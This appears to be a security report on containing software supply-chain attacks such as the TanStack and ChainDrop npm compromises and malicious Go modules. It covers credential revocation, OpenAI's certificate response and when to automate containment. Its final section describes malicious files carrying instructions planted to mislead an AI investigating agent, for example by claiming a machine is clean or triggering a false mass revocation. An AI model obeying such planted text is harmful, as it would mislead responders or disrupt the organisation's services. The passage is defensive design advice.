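The researchers collected 12.3 million entries from Go's public index, narrowed them down to 60,232 suspicious modules and found 2,289 malicious versions. Attackers had copied genuine modules, added a hidden downloader and published the result under other names. In June 2025, the researchers noted that the GitHub repository was gone for 74 of these versions, but Go's module proxy still supplied all 74 in July.

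Bae and Yagemann also report that, of 1,586 versions whose repositories were gone by August, they had obtained 1,577 (99.4%) from the proxy in July. Some of those repositories may still have been online in July, so this is weaker evidence than the 74, which were already gone from GitHub when the researchers tried the proxy. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the malicious versions after the researchers reported them.

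npm and PyPI store packages themselves, so removal there does stop direct downloads. Copies can still remain in company proxies, in the caches of laptops and build servers, and in container images. A lockfile can turn one of these copies into a new infection. If it lists the malicious version, an install on a clean machine fails because the registry no longer has the file. On a machine with the file in its cache, the same install can succeed.

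Before agents resume work, the company has to remove the malicious version from its proxy and caches and correct the lockfile in every branch that lists it. Microsoft also recommends rebuilding shared machine images, because future build jobs would otherwise start with the infected cache. Repositories need checking too, because deleting the package doesn't remove the files that malware has added to them. ChainDrop can add its settings files to many branches, and the May worm could add an automated workflow, disguised as a routine code scan, that sends out the repository's secrets.

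### Replacing credentials before attackers use them

An infected machine can expose credentials that were never stored on it. Microsoft found that ChainDrop uses each stolen login to request more secrets from cloud services and password stores. The May worm read secrets from the build program's memory on GitHub's build servers, including those that GitHub hides in its logs. Responders should therefore replace every credential the infected account could access, even if there is no sign of misuse.

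Marinho would replace npm tokens first, to stop the worm from spreading, and then GitHub, cloud and other credentials. The old tokens also need to be cancelled, because creating new ones may not disable them. Staff should look for tokens they don't recognise too, because cancelling only the stolen token leaves the attackers with access through any others they created.

Malware can use a stolen credential within minutes, while the people behind it may take days. A credential stolen from an Nx contributor on 11 May led to the malicious Nx Console release a week later. Grafana Labs, a data visualization software company hit by the same worm, had its source code stolen within six days. These are only individual cases, and attackers with a specific target could move much faster. Still, the cases suggest that revoking publishing credentials can't wait for a full investigation, and that it is worth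 checking again several days later.

Grafana's case shows why a second check matters. A build server automatically installed a malicious TanStack package, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack*. The company noticed on 11 May and quickly replaced many GitHub tokens. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says the company believed it had replaced every credential involved, but "We missed one." teiss' *Grafana says missed GitHub token enabled repository breach* adds that the company later found that a workflow it had first considered unaffected was compromised.

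Attackers used the missed token to get into Grafana's GitHub repositories and copy its code. The security company Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had changed any code delivered to users, and Grafana Labs (2026) found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

A careful team can easily miss a token when many are exposed. If an organisation has 200 exposed tokens and a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has an 87% chance of missing at least one. An automatic inventory and short-lived credentials both help.

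The organisation should next check what the attackers did with the credentials. If a build installed the malicious version and then released a package, that package is suspect even if it has a valid signed build record, because the TanStack malware published packages with genuine records. The organisation should report any malicious release to the registry immediately and warn its users. CSA Singapore also recommends reviewing cloud and source code accounts for unauthorised access since the installation. On machines with the ChainDrop trap, a file records when the trap started, which helps to date the exposure, but the malware deletes its own records after 24 hours.

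Marinho advises rebuilding any machine where the malware definitely ran, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and checking the restored system before returning it to use.

### OpenAI's response to the TanStack attack

In May 2026, the TanStack malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the malicious versions appeared, says the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories these employees could open and copied a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, changed its software or misused the credentials.

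OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, ended users' login sessions and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories. It temporarily restricted the release of new code, examined how users and credentials had behaved, and hired an outside investigation firm. These steps match most of those in the budget above. The company published no times for them, so outsiders can't judge whether it met any time limit. It listed isolation first but didn't say whether isolation came before revocation.

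The repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Computers use these certificates to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. But if OpenAI had revoked its macOS certificate immediately, Apple's security checks might have blocked new downloads and first launches of the real apps as well.

OpenAI instead arranged for Apple's approval system, called notarization, to reject new apps signed with the old certificate. macOS blocks apps without this approval by default, so a fake app would run only if the user deliberately overrode the block. The company checked that nobody had already used the certificate to get unexpected software approved. It then gave users until 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, to install apps signed with a new certificate. It said it would revoke the old certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

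That delay looks reasonable because the block on new approvals removed most of the danger right away. A month's delay would be much harder to defend for an npm token, since anyone who holds one can publish immediately.

OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for new packages after the axios attack about six weeks earlier. The two devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Enforcing the minimum age at a registry proxy avoids this kind of gap.

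### Which steps to automate

NIST suggests automating some containment steps, such as moving an infected machine to an isolated network or stopping an infected container, while still letting staff choose actions themselves. Whether to automate a step depends on how much harm would come from a false alarm and from waiting for a person.

Suppose p is the probability that an alarm is real, F is the harm of acting on a false alarm, and L is the harm of waiting an hour when the alarm is real. Acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Immediate action is better when:

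p > F / (F + L)

The amounts in this table are made up, but the differences between the actions are realistic.

| Action | Harm of a false alarm (F) | Harm of an hour's delay (L) | Automate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a version | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Pause the agents that installed it | $500 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Isolate one machine | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
| Revoke all of the organisation's credentials | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% |
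| Erase a machine that is already isolated | $5,000 | $50 | 99% |

A block takes seconds to undo, so even a weak alarm justifies it. Revoking credentials en masse shuts down working services, and people may need days to restore them all. Erasing an isolated machine destroys evidence and gains almost nothing, because the malware can no longer reach anyone.

The detector results discussed earlier give a rough estimate of p. At npm's volume, GuardDog would raise about 740 false alarms a day. If there are 18 malicious packages a day and GuardDog catches 90% of them, about 2% of its alarms are real. That is high enough to justify an automatic block but not isolating machines. If GuardDog and IntelGuard must both flag a package, about 11% of the alarms are real, which is high enough to justify isolation. An organisation's figures will differ, since it installs only a small selection of npm's packages.

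Alarms are much more reliable once researchers have identified the malware. Bae and Yagemann's scanner, which looked for one Go malware campaign, flagged 2,297 versions, of which only eight were false alarms. Those eight contained legitimate commands that download and run official installers for developer tools such as Docker and Homebrew.

Mistakes like these could stop a whole company from working if an automatic system isolated every computer with a popular tool. The system should therefore need a person's approval to isolate more than a set number of machines, such as 20. The first block and the pause can still cover everyone.

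Only a person should start a mass revocation of credentials, even when the alarm is almost certainly real, because someone has to confirm that the affected machines are offline. Meanwhile, software can list the credentials to revoke. It can also automatically revoke a single agent's short-lived token once that agent's machine is frozen, since a false alarm would interrupt only one task.

### AI agents as responders

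AI has helped to find malicious packages quickly. During the ChainDrop attack, Elastic's package monitor, which uses a language model, sent an alert at around 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time. If that means daylight time, which applies in August, the alert came four minutes after the first malicious release and 38 minutes before the first public alarm. StepSecurity's AI-based scanner also flagged the TanStack packages within minutes.

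In the npm detector tests described earlier, one language model missed more than half of the malicious versions and another missed only 6%. Those tests measured detection, but containment requires different decisions. An agent that correctly recognises malware could still isolate the wrong machine, overlook an infected one or revoke a token too early. OpenAI and Infinum don't mention using AI agents for any of these decisions, so their experience provides no error rate for containment.

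Agents seem most useful for the searches in step 3 and the log reviews in step 7. An agent could search thousands of lockfiles and match each infected machine with the credentials it held. A missed machine does more harm than a false match, so the agent's list should include doubtful cases for a person to check.

An investigating agent also needs protection from the malware. It should read copies of suspicious files in an isolated container without credentials, and never open an infected project as its working folder. The files may contain instructions written to mislead it, for example by claiming that a machine is clean. If the agent could also revoke credentials, an attacker might use a fake alarm to trick it into shutting down the company's services. Giving the agent read-only access to logs avoids this. Separate software then carries out the block and the pause under fixed rules.

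An organisation can measure an agent's errors by replaying old alerts and comparing its decisions with what investigators found. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 300 independent cases, its rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%. The test should include harmless alerts and machines with several exposed credentials, and count missed tokens separately from missed machines.
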